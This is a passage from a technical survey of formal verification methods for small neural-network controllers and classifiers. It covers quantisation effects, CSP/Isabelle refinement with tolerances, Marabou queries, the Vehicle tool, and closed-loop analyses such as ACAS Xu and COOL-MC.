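In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) used a general model checker, nuXmv, to find how large an input error a network could tolerate. The network distinguishes two types of leukaemia from genetic data and has 6 inputs, 20 hidden nodes and 2 outputs. They allowed each input to change by a whole-number percentage, started with a wide range, and narrowed it until nuXmv found no change that altered the diagnosis, which happened at ±11%.

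There are 23 whole percentages from −11 to 11, so if the noise affects all six inputs, each patient's data has 23⁶, or about 148 million, noisy versions. Naseer and colleagues say they chose a checker that can use solvers because this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Checkers that store sets of states as decision diagrams, a compact kind of graph, tend to run out of memory.

The result has the same gap as a check on selected grid points, since it covers errors of 10% and 11% but not 10.5%. Naseer and colleagues say that the figure assumes whole percentages. nuXmv can handle real numbers, so this restriction was their choice. The figure also applies only to the 32 of 34 test-set patients whom the network diagnosed correctly, and it could be lower for some other patients.

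### Verdicts that change with the number of bits

A network that passes at 6 bits may fail at 8, and one that passes at both 6 and 10 bits may still fail at a precision in between.

Giacobbe and colleagues show this with a small network. One part of it takes the input 3/2, halves it, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 3/2. The device cuts off any digits that don't fit:

| Step | Eighths | Quarters | Halves |
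|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 × 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 − result | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| result × 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network computes the exact answer, 3/8, when its precision is eighths. Its result is too low with quarters and too high with halves. If the specification requires a result above 0.3, the network passes with halves, fails with quarters and passes again with eighths. With halves, the error in the first step happens to push the final result upwards. An engineer who tested only halves and eighths would miss the failure with quarters.

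To find out how often this matters, they compared the verdicts for the original digit network with those for its quantised versions. They used the 244 images for which every check finished:

| Bits | Original robust, quantised not | Quantised robust, original not | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 | 8 | 69 (28%) |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 20 (8%) |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 (3%) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 (1%) |
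| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 (1%) |

The figure for 6 bits is less serious than it looks, because ordinary testing would have revealed most of these cases. At least 52 of the 61 cases in the first column are among the 65 images that the 6-bit network misread before anyone changed a pixel. The disagreements at 9 and 10 bits are rarer but harder to notice, because those networks are about as accurate as the original.

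Counterexamples transfer between the original and quantised networks less reliably than verdicts do. At 10 bits, 20 images were vulnerable in both networks, but in about four of these cases the change that fooled the original network did not fool the quantised one. A network can therefore be vulnerable on an image even if the other network's counterexample doesn't fool it.

Sena and colleagues checked 27 properties of the iris network at every width from 6 to 32 bits, and 25 properties of the vowel network from 7 to 32 bits. Most verdicts for the iris network stayed the same. These four properties, two from each network, show how the others could behave:

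| Property | Passes at | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Iris versicolor, inputs vary by 40% of their range | 6, 8, 12–32 bits | 7, 9–11 bits |
| Iris setosa, inputs vary by 50% of their range | 6, 7, 32 bits | 8–31 bits |
| Letter U, second-smallest region of images | 7, 8, 10, 12–32 bits | 9, 11 bits |
| Letter A, second-smallest region of images | 7–13 bits | 14–32 bits, with two timeouts |

Sena and colleagues suggest that these properties are close to the limit of what the network can satisfy, so a small change in the arithmetic can determine whether they hold. Properties became less safe as the input regions grew, which fits that explanation.

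Of the networks in these experiments, the 6-bit iris network most resembles the discretised network in the York case study. All six bits represent the sign and the whole part, so its weights are whole numbers, and its inputs, which the researchers scale to between 0 and 1, can only be 0 or 1. It satisfied all 27 properties, whereas the 7-bit version violated eight and the 16-bit version violated three. The 6-bit version probably did best because so few inputs were left that could violate a property.

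Rounding can also affect a property without visibly reducing accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and looked for the largest difference in prediction between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average error on the test set stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at all precisions.

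### A balancing controller at five precisions

The 2019 preprint includes a controller experiment that the later paper leaves out. The task is to balance a pole on a cart by moving the cart left or right, which is similar to balancing the two-wheeled robot. The network has four inputs (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and how fast it changes), hidden layers of 32 and 16 nodes, and one output. Giacobbe and colleagues trained it for 8 bits, then converted it to 6, 7, 9 and 10 bits.

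They measured performance in simulation, where the top score is 1,000. They also used the solver to find the largest difference between the outputs of each pair of networks, to within 0.1, over a set of starting positions:

| Bits | Average score | Largest difference from the 8-bit network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.5 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 67.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1,000 | – |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

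Removing a single bit made the controller unusable, while adding one did no harm in simulation but changed some outputs. The finer format can hold every 8-bit weight exactly, so these changes probably come from the network rounding its signals in finer steps.

An exact refinement check would fail for all four converted networks. It would reject both the 9-bit controller, which balances the pole perfectly in simulation, and the 6-bit controller, which drops it almost at once. The two controllers differ in how far they deviate from the original network, but FDR's verdict doesn't include the size of the deviation.

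When Giacobbe and colleagues widened the set of inputs to cover the positions seen in 20 simulated runs, the solver didn't finish several comparisons within 24 hours, even though the network had only 53 nodes. For the 8-bit and 9-bit networks, they could establish only that the difference was below 1.

### Conversions that preserve the network's decisions

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) instead requires agreement from the start and searches for the fewest bits that achieve it. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, proposes a number of bits for each layer. ESBMC then checks whether the converted network always makes the same decision as the original, meaning that the same output is the largest. If not, ESBMC returns an input on which the two networks disagree, and the next proposal must match the original's decision on that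 input.

For the five aircraft networks in the study, the search gave 5 to 14 bits per layer. Two small iris and seed networks needed 4 bits in one layer and 3 in the other. The check on two digit networks succeeded when at most ten of the 784 pixels could vary and timed out when all could. Every successful run accepted the first proposal, so the experiments did not test how well the loop uses counterexamples.

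Accuracy fell even though the checker had found the converted networks equivalent to the originals. One iris network went from 93% to 83%, and a digit network from 92% to 87%. This happened because the check covered only a small region around one example of each class, and outside those regions the converted networks evidently classified some inputs differently.

CEG4N rounds only the weights and biases and keeps the calculations in double-precision floating point, so its check doesn't cover a device that calculates only in integers. Its definition of agreement compares only which output is largest, which doesn't suit a controller like the balancing robot's. That network has a single output, so any two such networks would count as equivalent.

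For a controller, it is useful to know how far apart the outputs of the original and quantised networks can be. QEBVerif bounds this difference, called the quantisation error. Cordeiro and colleagues list it among the tools that use mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. In general, such a program can contain the equations of both networks, and solving it finds the input where their outputs differ most. If the largest difference is 0.02 and the original network stays within 0.05 of its specification, the quantised network stays within 0.07. The bound derived by hand in the previous section has the same purpose but can be much looser.

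### Networks that run in floating point

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers. The gaps between these numbers are tiny for small values and widen as the values grow. Around 100 million, neighbouring values are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting before adding 1 gives 1.

Proofs about real-valued networks ignore rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how Jia and Rinard searched for and found inputs that violate a property in floating point after a verifier had proved it for real numbers. Rounding errors of this size can change a decision only where two outputs are nearly equal, but an attacker can search for exactly those inputs. Zombori and colleagues constructed networks with a backdoor that a verifier can't detect if it ignores numerical precision. Real-valued verifiers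 have also reported counterexamples that didn't exist in the floating-point network, on some benchmarks from an annual competition for verification tools.

The order of the additions is often unknown. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging trained networks, does not record it. Parallel processors may add numbers in an order that varies between runs, and some software chooses its algorithm based on the workload. A proof that assumes one order may not hold for others. Integer arithmetic removes this problem as long as no intermediate total overflows or saturates, and Cordeiro and colleagues mention it as a way to make results easier to reproduce.

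The effect is probably small for the balancing robot, because Attala's single-precision and double-precision programs agreed so closely. A difference that small can't affect a motor, but it would make an exact comparison fail.

### Checking at the robot's own precision

If the robot runs a quantised network and the FDR model performs the same calculation, the check is exact for every input in the model, with no discretisation error to estimate. The calculations are the same only if they use the same numbers, rounding rule and any look-up tables, round at the same points, and handle overflow in the same way.

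The balancing robot's network is small enough to check on every possible input. In the 8-bit format with steps of 1/64, each of its two inputs has 65 values from 0 to 1, so there are only 4,225 pairs. These pairs cover every input the network can receive, provided the sensor readings are first converted to the same format.

The York encoding would need adjusting to match a fixed-point device, which adds the full products and then rounds the total. The encoding sends each product separately on `nodeOut`. If the model rounds each product to 64ths before adding, the inputs 32 and 13 give 48 at the hidden node instead of the device's 49. To avoid this, `nodeOut` has to carry whole numbers up to 5,056. That requires about 40,000 declared events, many more than in the earlier examples, but the number of inputs stays the same. Alternatively, a single process could calculate the whole node, so the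 products would not need to be events.

A comparison with the conventional controller would still need a tolerance, but properties of the network alone, such as "the output never exceeds 1", can be checked without one. FDR would find the violation of this property at the input pair (1, 1), which a proof about the original network would not reveal.

The computation needed for this exactness grows quickly with the number of inputs. The pole-balancing controller has four 8-bit inputs, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations before the model includes any of the 48 hidden nodes. The digit network has 784 inputs, so only a solver is realistic.

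If an engineer reduces the precision so that the check fits into FDR, the result is no longer exact for the network on the robot. The iris network passed every property at 6 bits but failed eight at 7, so a coarser check cannot be assumed to approximate a finer one. Without a bound on how much the outputs differ, a pass at 3 values per signal does not prove anything about the outputs of an 8-bit network on the robot or of the real-valued original.

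## Machine-assisted proof: keeping the real-valued network and allowing a tolerance

FDR needs a branch for every value, but a mathematical proof can use a variable. The single statement "for every real number x, this edge sends 1.22838x" covers infinitely many cases. Attala and colleagues therefore used Isabelle for their main result. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program in which a person builds a proof with some automatic help and the machine checks every step.

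Isabelle suits general arguments about processes and events, but showing that one trained network stays close to a formula requires working through the combinations of active and clipped ReLUs. The York group does that part with Marabou, the fastest solver in Attala's earlier tests. Both halves of the proof keep the trained weights and biases.

### One cycle as a contract

For the proofs in Isabelle, the group translates RoboChart models into Circus, a language that adds variables and data types to CSP. Its channels can carry real numbers. The meaning of a Circus process is a reactive contract, made up of three formulas. The precondition gives the conditions under which the process does not diverge. The pericondition describes what has happened so far when the process is waiting for an event, and what it may refuse next. The postcondition describes the events of a finished run.

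These formulas contain the same information as FDR's strictest check, so a controller that reads its inputs and then stops for good would fail.

In Attala's thesis, the contract for one cycle of the conventional angle controller comes down to four stages:

| Events so far | What the controller must accept next |
|---|---|
| none | `anewError` with any value e |
| `anewError.e` | `adiff` with any value d |
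| `anewError.e`, `adiff.d` | `angleOutputE` with the value P × e + D × d |
| all three | nothing, because the cycle is over |

The letters e and d stand for any real numbers, so these rows describe the whole cycle. The network's contract also has one stage for each hidden node, but these stages disappear when the internal events are hidden. The theory had no general rule for hiding events in a contract, so Attala defined one that works for contracts of this form. Once the internal events are hidden, the two contracts differ only in the value in the third row.

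### Refinement with a tolerance

That one difference makes ordinary refinement fail. Suppose the unpublished gains P and D are 0.9 and 0.1. For an error of 0.5 and a rate of change of 0.2, the controller sends 0.47 and the network sends about 0.4628.

The 2025 definition of conformance accounts for this by loosening the specification. Let S be the specification, C a set of channels and ε the tolerance. Approx(ε, C, S) is a process that behaves like S, except that whenever S can send a value on a channel in C, it can send any value within ε of that value. An implementation conforms to S if it refines Approx(ε, C, S).

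For the angle controller, the loosened specification would look like this in CSP notation:

```
WIDE = anewError?e -> adiff?d ->
       (|~| v : [P*e + D*d - eps, P*e + D*d + eps]
            @ angleOutputE!v -> WIDE)
```

FDR can't check this specification because its internal choice ranges over infinitely many real numbers, but Isabelle can reason about it. The network meets the specification if its output always lies in the permitted range.

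The tolerance applies only to the values on the chosen channels. A network that sends its output before the second input arrives, or never sends an output, fails however large ε is. With ε = 0, conformance is ordinary refinement. The 2023 definition applied the tolerance to every output rather than to a chosen set of channels.

Attala and colleagues (2023) prove that if the conventional controller refines a more abstract specification, and the network conforms to the controller within a given tolerance, then the network conforms to the abstract specification within the same tolerance. Engineers can therefore develop the conventional software by ordinary refinement and replace the controller with the network at the end.

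### From events to one inequality

Proving conformance directly from the definition would mean comparing traces and refusals for every new network. The first theorem in the 2025 paper removes most of that work. It applies to any fully connected ReLU network and any conventional controller whose contract follows the pattern in the table. The network conforms if

|N(x) − y| ≤ ε

for every input x and every output y that the specification allows for x. Here N includes the scaling of the inputs and the scaling back of the output. If there are several outputs, each has to meet the condition.

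The inequality is enough because the output value is the only difference left between the two contracts.

When a specification allows several outputs for the same input, the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. It requires the network to stay close to all of the permitted outputs, although staying close to one would be enough for refinement. This makes no difference for the balancing controller, which allows only one output for each input.

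The theorem contains no particular weights, so after retraining an engineer only has to check the inequality again.

### Cutting the inputs into intervals

The engineer uses Marabou to search for an input that violates the inequality. Attala and colleagues explain that Marabou, unlike Isabelle, cannot handle a condition on every value in a range of real numbers. So they divide the square of possible inputs into small boxes, by cutting each input's range into intervals, and compare the network's output with fixed numbers in each box.

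Let F be the control law, and let *low* and *high* be the corners of a box where both inputs are smallest and largest. In the 2025 version, the query asks whether the box contains an input x with

N(x) ≥ F(low) + ε + δ  or  N(x) ≤ F(high) − ε − δ

The small constant δ is needed because Marabou accepts "at least" constraints but not "more than" constraints. A violation is a difference of more than ε, so the query tests for a difference of at least ε + δ.

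In the box where e runs from 0.50 to 0.51 and d from 0.20 to 0.21, the law with the assumed gains gives 0.47 at the low corner and 0.48 at the high corner. If ε is 0.085, Marabou searches for an output of at least 0.555001 or at most 0.394999. No such output exists, because the network's outputs in this box run from 0.4628 to 0.4729.

This comparison is valid only if the control law is monotone, which here means that raising an input never lowers the output. F(x) then lies between F(low) and F(high) everywhere in the box, so an output close enough to both is close enough to F(x). The law e − d is not monotone in this sense. In the box where both inputs run from 0 to 0.1, it gives 0 at the low and high corners but 0.1 when e is 0.1 and d is 0, so a network could pass the query and still be wrong by almost ε + 0.1. For such a law, the engineer could instead use the two corners where the law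 is smallest and largest.

The inputs must also be bounded, because finitely many intervals of fixed width cannot cover an infinite range. The proof does not apply to a sensor reading outside these bounds.

### Real and spurious counterexamples

If a violation exists, Marabou returns the input that causes it. Attala and colleagues suggest retraining the network with such inputs. But in the 2025 version, the engineer should first calculate the control law's value at that exact input, because the query compared the network with the law's values at the corners of the box.

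Suppose ε is 0.015 in the box above. Marabou then searches for an input where the network's output is about 0.465 or less, and it could return (0.5, 0.2), where the output is 0.4628. But the law gives 0.47 at that point, so the difference is only about 0.007, which is within ε. Smaller boxes would remove this false alarm.

The 2023 version has the opposite weakness. It searches for outputs below F(low) − ε or above F(high) + ε, so every counterexample is real, but a network that passes can still be wrong by up to ε plus the change in the law across the box. The thesis treats this condition as equivalent to the original inequality, but it is weaker. The 2025 version corrects the bounds, so the width of the boxes now counts against ε instead of adding to it.

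### How much of 0.085 comes from the intervals

For the balancing robot, Attala and colleagues used inputs from 0 to 1, cut each range into 100 intervals, and set δ to 0.000001. They obtained a tolerance of ε = 0.085, or 8.5% of the range from 0 to 1. The queries show only that the difference is less than ε + δ, which is 0.085001. Searching for differences of at least ε would have removed the extra δ.

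The paper does not divide the 0.085 into training error and interval width, but the network's weights are enough to estimate the split. When both inputs are 1, the network outputs 0.999 and the law gives P + D. These differ by at most about 0.085, so P + D must be between roughly 0.91 and 1.09. The law therefore changes by about 0.01 across a box of width 0.01, whatever the exact gains are. Interval width accounts for that much of the 0.085, so the network and the controller differ by at most about 0.075.

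The tolerance could be much smaller, because with the gains assumed above, the largest difference anywhere in the square would be about 0.015. Marabou can confirm a proposed tolerance but does not find the smallest one.

With ten intervals per input, the interval width alone would contribute about 0.1 to the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.085 could not have been proved. With a thousand intervals, the width would contribute 0.001, but the number of boxes would rise from 10,000 to a million.

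It is unclear how many boxes the researchers checked. The thesis specifies one query for every pair of intervals, which means 10,000 queries here, and the theorem requires all of them. The 2025 paper describes one query per interval and uses the same index for both inputs in its example. Taken literally, that gives 100 queries, which cover only the boxes where both inputs fall in the same interval, or 1% of the square.

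### Cutting the inputs or discretising the weights

Both methods replace a continuous range with a finite number of cases. FDR checks a network whose weights differ from the trained ones, and only at a few selected inputs. Marabou checks the trained weights, and each of its cases is a box containing every real input between its edges. Coarse intervals can make a network fail the check even though it satisfies the property, but they can't make a network that violates the property pass.

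As with FDR, the work grows quickly with the number of inputs: a hundred intervals for each of ten inputs would give 10²⁰ boxes.

For this particular controller, the intervals may not be needed at all. Marabou also accepts linear constraints that involve inputs and outputs together, as the queries in a talk by Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, show. The balancing law is linear, so an engineer could look through the whole square for an input with

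N(e, d) − P × e − D × d ≥ ε

and use a second query for errors in the other direction. Two queries would then replace 10,000, and the intervals would take up none of the tolerance. Cutting up the inputs remains useful for control laws that are monotone but not linear.

### Tolerances in a larger program

The method covers only controllers that read all their inputs before sending any output, then start the next cycle with no memory of the previous one. Simple networks work this way. The method also needs a conventional controller as the specification, which engineers rarely have for a network that recognises images.

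Attala also found that conformance is not transitive. Suppose three controllers always send 0.40, 0.47 and 0.54 respectively. With a tolerance of 0.085, the first conforms to the second and the second to the third, but the first does not conform to the third because they differ by 0.14. An engineer who replaces a network several times should therefore compare each new version with the original controller, or add up the tolerances.

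Conformance is also not compositional in general, so replacing one part of a program with a conforming part doesn't guarantee that the whole program conforms. Suppose the software sounds an alarm when the correction exceeds 0.5. If the controller sends 0.51 and the network sends 0.49, only the controller triggers the alarm, and a tolerance on numbers does not cover a missing event.

The 2025 paper relies on compositionality for one step, going from a single cycle to endless repetition. This is plausible because the controllers have no memory, so the software does not carry an error from one cycle into the next. Attala and colleagues also used Isabelle to prove key properties that make conformance a simulation relation, a standard way of matching two systems step by step. A fixed tolerance is still not transitive, as the three controllers above show.

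When the software only adds the network's output to other numbers, the tolerance has a predictable effect on the result. For example, Attala proved that in the robot with its conventional controller, both motors receive the tilt multiplied by the gain P when P is nonzero, all other gains are zero, and the tilt is within its limit. With the network in place, the same property holds to within the tolerance.

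### Trust in the solver and work done by hand

The proof depends on Marabou's finding that no violation exists. A counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but a finding that none exists has to be trusted unless the solver also provides a proof. Marabou can produce a certificate, which is a record of its proof steps that another program can check. Attala and colleagues intend these certificates to justify using ε in Isabelle, and they cite existing work on reconstructing solver proofs there. They describe that reconstruction as a step towards connecting the two tools, so for now the link still relies on trust in Marabou.

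RoboTool generates the Circus model automatically, and another program converts it into a form that Isabelle accepts. The translation from that form into contracts was still being automated in 2025, and a mistake in a manual step could result in a correct proof about the wrong contract. The contracts also describe a network that calculates its nodes in a fixed order. The group used FDR to justify this order only for networks of certain sizes, as described in the case study.

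The proof also ignores rounding on the robot, though for this network the effect is tiny compared with 0.085.

Marabou is one of many network verifiers. Their developers compare them in a yearly competition, most recently held in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers run every tool on standard hardware and use common file formats for networks and properties, to compare the tools' speed and ability to handle large problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the previous round, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems.

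The balancing robot's network has two nodes, far fewer than such tools can handle. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Vehicle* that verifiers could already handle networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes. The number of inputs is likely to limit the York method before the number of nodes does, because the number of boxes depends on the inputs. The common formats make it easier to replace Marabou with a faster tool.

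### Vehicle and the car in a crosswind

Vehicle is a language for specifying properties of neural networks. An engineer writes a property once, and the compiler translates it into a training objective, queries for a verifier and definitions for a proof assistant. In 2025, Attala and colleagues noted that Vehicle left the verification of the surrounding system to a separate prover. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues connected Vehicle to four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra.

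Daggitt and colleagues split the proof in two. A solver shows that the network has a certain property, and a person uses the prover to show that the whole system is safe with *any* function that has this property. Together, these results prove that the system is safe with this network. Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to verify systems this way, by Teuber and others, who joined the two halves with pen and paper.

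Their main example is a car on a straight road with a crosswind. The road extends 3 units to either side of the centre. In each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s₁ and the previous one s₀, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The solver has to show that

|N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. This is the same kind of condition as in the York theorem. The network must stay within 1.25 of the linear control law −2s₁ + s₀.

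A short calculation shows why this keeps the car on the road. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three successive positions, g the latest change in wind speed, and r the network's deviation from the law. In the car's equations of motion, the velocity cancels out and leaves

p₂ = 2(p₁ − s₁) − (p₀ − s₀) + g + r

The two bracketed terms are sensor errors, so the size of p₂ is less than 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1.25 = 3. The car is therefore still on the road and its next sensor reading is again within 3.25, so the same argument applies at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this by induction in all four provers.

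The tolerance of 1.25 is therefore exactly the part of the road's width that remains after allowing for the wind and the sensor. The York tolerance of 0.085 measures how closely the network follows the old controller. It is not based on a calculation of how much error the robot can withstand before it falls.

Vehicle turns the property into two queries for Marabou, one for each direction of error, and writes them without intervals, in terms of the network's scaled inputs. Daggitt's slides give the first as 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75, where x₀ and x₁ are the scaled readings and y₀ is the output.

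### A drug pump, and a network the prover cannot see

The second example in Daggitt and colleagues has continuous dynamics. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes sets the dose of the antibiotic vancomycin from five inputs: the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The solver shows that the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines then shows that the concentration stays within the limit after any number of doses, provided each dose has passed its peak before the next is given.

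The formula for the peak contains exponentials, which the Vehicle property replaces with fixed upper and lower bounds. Rocq proves that the true values lie between these bounds. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so the researchers had to adapt the property slightly, as in York.

In all four provers, the network is a function with no visible contents, and its verified property is an axiom or an assumption. The York model instead describes every node and layer as a process with its own weights. Daggitt and colleagues argue that this level of detail is impractical for realistic networks, which may have millions of weights. They also know of no practical case that requires reasoning about a network's interior. Earlier attempts to put trained networks into Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra ran into scaling problems.

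The balancing robot's network is small enough that its size is no obstacle. The York model also includes events and refusals, so it can express deadlock and the order of communications. The two examples built with Vehicle treat the software as a function that runs once per step, but they include the physical system being controlled, which the York proof leaves out. One models the car's motion, and the other models the drug in the patient's blood.

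Vehicle has the same trust problem. The prover checks neither Marabou's reasoning nor the Vehicle compiler, so a mistake in either could introduce a false axiom. Daggitt and colleagues expect provers to be able to check solver certificates in future, and Imandra already has a verified checker for them.

A simpler mistake is to retrain the network and forget to verify it again. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle guards against this by storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file and checking that the file still matches it when the prover checks the proof. The Isabelle and Imandra versions don't yet do this, so an engineer who uses them has to make sure that the verified network is the one that runs on the device.

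## Closed-loop analyses: the network together with the robot's motion

A proof that the network refines the old controller, with or without a tolerance, does not show that the robot stays upright. The software model contains no gravity, motors or wheels, so the motor settings in the model have no effect on the next sensor reading.

As a very crude model of a balancing robot, suppose that the lean grows by half in every time step unless the controller corrects it:

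next lean = 1.5 × lean − correction

If the controller sends a correction equal to the lean, the lean halves at every step. If a badly tuned controller sends only 0.4 times the lean, the lean grows by 10% a step, and a robot that starts out leaning 1 degree passes 30 degrees after 36 steps. A network that copies the badly tuned controller perfectly would pass the refinement check even though the robot would fall over.

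A closed-loop analysis includes equations for the motion, so an engineer can ask about the robot itself, for example whether its lean ever exceeds 30 degrees. It also shows what a tolerance means physically. If the network's correction is always within ε of the lean, the next lean is at most half the current one plus ε. A robot that starts within 2ε of upright therefore stays within 2ε.

The methods below all leave the network's weights unchanged. Reachability is undecidable for real-valued loops that run indefinitely, so each method simplifies something else or narrows the question.

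### Rounding the state instead of the weights

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined an early version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, in which neural networks replaced a large look-up table. It has 45 ReLU networks, each with 6 layers of 50 nodes. Once a second, one of them commands either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous command and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

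The system rounds the positions, speeds and headings before it passes them to the network, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. With position steps of 500 feet, for example, an intruder 1,730 feet to the east falls in the cell from 1,500 to 2,000 feet, and the network receives the midpoint, 1,750. One run of the network therefore determines its command for the whole cell. The method works for networks of any size or type.

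The search works backwards from collisions. Bak and Tran divided all the states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier under a given command. It then runs the networks on every rounded state in that earlier region and discards the states in which they would have given a different command. The program repeats these steps, going back one second each time. If no states are left, the collisions in that piece can't happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in a remaining state, where the system is not yet active, there is a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

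The flight model is idealised. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft obeys every command immediately. Even so, the search usually found an unsafe path within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such paths without rounding, the original networks also led to collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it, but the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

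Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged 0.07 collisions each. In 150 million such simulations, the aircraft that carries the system never collided while flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles an hour). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They warn that it does not prove the original system safe, because the original networks could give a different command somewhere inside a cell. They also prove that repeatedly refining the cells must end either with a safe rounded system or with a real collision in the original, but neither outcome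 proves the original safe.

An engineer can close this gap by installing the rounding step on the aircraft, so that the system in flight is the one in the proof. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, though it usually makes control slightly worse. The analysis could still miss a collision, because it checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, which can fall between two checks.

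An earlier analysis of a similar but simpler system calculated sets that contain everything the unrounded system could do, so its proof holds without rounding on the aircraft. The analysis took 227 hours of processor time for a single pair of speeds. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method checked the larger networks in 61 seconds, but only for the rounded system.

### Building a finite model from a trained policy

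If the robot's surroundings already have finitely many states, no rounding is necessary. For this case, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) designed COOL-MC, a tool for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that chooses an action in each state.

The engineer gives COOL-MC a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the possible actions and the probability of each next state. COOL-MC starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The resulting model has only one action in each state, so the model checker Storm can calculate the probability of any outcome. In a standard test, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake on which only a third of its moves go as intended. With the trained network choosing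 its moves, the agent fell into the water with probability 0.18.

Following a single policy also makes the model smaller. For an agent avoiding two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. With the policy's choices fixed, the model had 29 million transitions and took 52 minutes to build and 4 minutes to check. A 12 × 12 grid was too large even with the policy fixed.

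Policies that choose their actions at random are harder to check, because the model must include every action the policy might choose. In one example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625, and the time taken rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes.

Recent applications are further from robotics. Another paper called *COOL-MC* (2026) examines a policy for maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to medicine. To use it for a balancing robot, an engineer could keep the exact neural network but would first have to approximate the robot's motion by dividing the lean and its rate of change into cells and estimating the probability of moving from each cell to the next.

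### Unrolling the loop for a solver

A solver can keep both the network and the state as real numbers if it checks only a fixed number of steps, k, as in the method of Akintunde and colleagues. The engineer makes k copies of the network and adds constraints that link each copy's output to the next copy's input. The property is false if the solver finds a run that reaches a bad state within k steps, but even if it finds none, the robot could still fail after step k.

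Induction can remove the limit on time. The solver checks runs of k steps that start in any state, including states the system may never reach. If none of these runs violates the property, and the first few steps from the real starting states are also safe, then no run of any length violates it. A violation is inconclusive because it may begin in an unreachable state, so the usual response is to try a larger k. The proof about the car in a crosswind worked the same way, with a single step.

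*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) combines the two techniques in a tool called whiRL 2.0, which uses Marabou as its solver. The paper's examples come from computer networking. One is Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It has 30 inputs (three measurements for each of the last ten time steps) and one hidden layer of 48 nodes.

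Marabou proved that Aurora eventually increases its sending rate if conditions on the connection remain excellent. It searched for two consecutive steps under such conditions without an increase and found none, so the rate must go up at least once in every two steps. This took a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually slows down when conditions remain poor needed five steps and about 4.5 hours. Five steps require five copies of the network, with 240 hidden nodes in total, and each additional copy can multiply the number of ReLU combinations by 2⁴⁸.

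A property can hold eventually without holding at each step. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes slows down even after a history of excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues used repeated queries to find a limit on how much it can slow down in one step.

These proofs include almost no physics. Consecutive inputs must agree on the nine time steps they share, but the three measurements for the new time step can take any values that fit the stated conditions. The results therefore hold however the internet responds within those conditions. A balancing robot would fail a check like this, because the check would allow any lean reading, including one that means the robot has fallen. A proof about the robot therefore needs equations of motion to restrict the possible readings.

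*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a later tool with the same two kinds of check. Other methods analyse the robot's motion together with the network. Solvers for linear constraints can't represent a sine or cosine exactly, so the method in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) places each curved function between two surfaces made of flat pieces. It encodes these bounds together with the exact network and calculates the range of each state variable one step at a time. Exact encodings of this kind are slow and need ReLU networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) found that two such tools supported only four of 12 standard problems.

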